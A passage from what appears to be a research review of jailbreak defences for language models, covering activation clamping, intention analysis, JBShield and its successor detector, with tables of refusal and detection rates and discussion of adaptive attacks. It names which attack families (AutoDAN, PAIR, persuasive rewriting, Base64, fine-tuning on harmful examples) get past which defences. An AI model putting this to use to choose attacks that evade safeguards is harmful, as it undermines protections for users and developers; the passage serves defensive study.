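Coalson and Hong took the other approach and made refusal harder to suppress, by training models to keep refusing when an attack disables one refusal direction. They found that PAIR and a few persuasive prompts still worked, because the model failed to recognise the implied harm and answered without refusing. One would expect this from a defence of the late step, refusal, since strengthening it helps little when the model doesn't recognise the harm that should trigger it.

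FlipAttack, which scrambles the text of the request, also succeeded in many cases where the model had decoded the request. A failure to decode therefore can't explain these successes, but these cases don't show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway.

### Keeping activations inside a boundary

Gao and colleagues based a defence on their idea that jailbreaks push activations out of a bounded region. Activation Boundary Defense replaces selected numbers $x$ in an activation with

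$$x' = \mu + \alpha \tanh\big(\beta(x-\mu)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is an average value for the layer. The function limits how far $x'$ can be from $\mu$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a number 0.2 above the average stays about 0.2 above it, while one 6 above ends up only about 2 above. An automated search chose the layers and settings, using GCG attacks in which a single suffix served every request. The layers it chose were mainly low and middle ones.

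The table shows how often Vicuna 7B refused, with and without the defence. COLD-Suffix is another method for finding suffixes.

| Attack | No defence | Boundary defence |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix for all requests | 87.5% | 99.7% |
| GCG, separate suffixes | 5.3% | 98.2% |
| COLD-Suffix | 59.9% | 98.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 82.1% | 97.7% |
| PAIR | 28.2% | 91.5% |
| AutoDAN | 2.5% | 20.8% |

The paper's abstract gives an average of over 98%, but the average for these six attacks is 84.3%. The defence worked well against other suffixes and PAIR as well as the attack used to tune it, but AutoDAN still avoided refusal about four times out of five. In a smaller test with 50 requests, the model refused 44% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of DeepInception prompts. Llama-2 7B refused at least 92% of prompts from each of four attacks, though it had already refused at least half of each without the defence.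 All these figures are again based only on counting stock refusal phrases.

The AutoDAN result also casts doubt on the explanation behind the defence. With the defence on, every attack's activations lay inside the sphere the researchers had drawn around most harmful prompts. If AutoDAN worked by moving activations out of that region, bringing them back should have restored refusal. Either the sphere poorly matches the region the model uses, or AutoDAN works in some other way.

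Intention Analysis, a defence that doesn't alter activations, covered more of the attacks in the smaller test. It asks the model to identify the purpose of a request before answering, and it stopped all four attacks on both Vicuna 7B and Llama-2. However, it lowered the average quality of Vicuna's answers from 3.28 to 2.69 out of 5, whereas the boundary defence left quality about the same. It also stopped only 2% of AutoDAN attacks on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

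### Attackers who know the defence

All these results concern attacks that were not designed against the defence being tested. An attacker who knows how a defence works can look for prompts that avoid it, so success against known families is weak evidence that the defence would stop such an attacker. For example, the middle-layer probe blocked most plain harmful requests but no adaptive attacks.

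Another defence, *JBShield* (2025), looks for two signals in a model's activations. The first, a "toxic concept", distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second, a "jailbreak concept", distinguishes jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. The researchers translated both into words using Mistral 7B's output matrix. The jailbreak concept gave words of agreement for PAIR, words about characters for AutoDAN and words about decoding for Base64.

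The paper concludes that models still recognise the harm in jailbreaks. The words associated with the toxic concept include "caution" and "warning" for GCG and PAIR, which supports this conclusion. But for Base64 they include "decode" and "received", which suggests that the signal reflected the format rather than the harm.

*Revisiting JBShield* found that attackers who knew the defence could get past it more than half the time in the strongest setting. Its authors then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures similarity to the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It compares these numbers, $f$, with the averages for plain harmful and plain harmless prompts using

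$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is a group's average and $\Sigma$ describes how its members vary. A given difference counts for more if the group normally varies little in that direction. The defence flags a prompt that is far from both groups, with a threshold intended to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. It doesn't need to flag plain harmful requests, since the model normally refuses those itself.

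The table shows how often each defence detected nine attacks on Llama-3 8B, with 50 prompts per attack.

| Attack | *JBShield* | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| Random-search attack | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzler (gives indirect clues) | 99% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
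| Base64 | 97% | 100% |

*JBShield* uses a separate detector for each of these attacks, and learns each one's jailbreak direction from 30 examples. The replacement uses a single detector and needs no jailbreak examples, which makes its coverage more impressive. It detected all the Base64 prompts, but it may have responded to their unusual format rather than to harm, since the closely related Llama-3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 in the pruning study. The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher for harmless text in Base64 or Zulu. PAIR prompts are in fluent ordinary language, and both defences missed them most often.

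When attackers knew about the replacement, their best success rate was 7%, and the search took about 13 times as many steps. This result is encouraging, but it covers one model and one general kind of attack, and a different kind might succeed more often. *HARC* didn't test prompts designed around its method, but it found that an attacker could undo the protection by retraining the model on about 160 harmful examples.

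### Why broad coverage is weak evidence of a shared cause

A defence can stop many families without acting on anything they have in common. If a model refused 95% of requests at random, nearly every attack would fail, however it worked. RepBend behaved similarly on Qwen, where it scored at most 0.032 on each of the four attacks but also refused every harmless request in both tests.

More selective defences can also work against many families for reasons other than a shared cause. Steering with jailbreak vectors may simply push the model towards refusal, while somewhat reducing its general ability. Decoding a request before passing it to a guard helps only where the guard couldn't read the original. A detector for unusual prompts can flag a cipher and a role-play for different reasons.

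The gaps in coverage are more informative. Persuasive rewriting often got past Latent Guard, CodeAttack was the hardest case for coupling, and AutoDAN mostly got past the boundary defence. If all families began with the same disturbance, a defence that repaired it should have worked against all of them. Separate causes explain the gaps better, though poor tuning or unfamiliar prompt formats could also produce them.

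Stronger evidence of a shared cause would come from a defence that used examples from one family to restore one early step of the model's processing to its state on the plain request. The defence would also have to stop families it wasn't tuned on, while still allowing harmless requests in the same formats. The boundary defence comes closest, because its designers tuned it on one kind of suffix and it acts mainly in the low and middle layers. But it limits extreme activations instead of restoring them to their values on the plain request, and it failed against most AutoDAN prompts in Vicuna.
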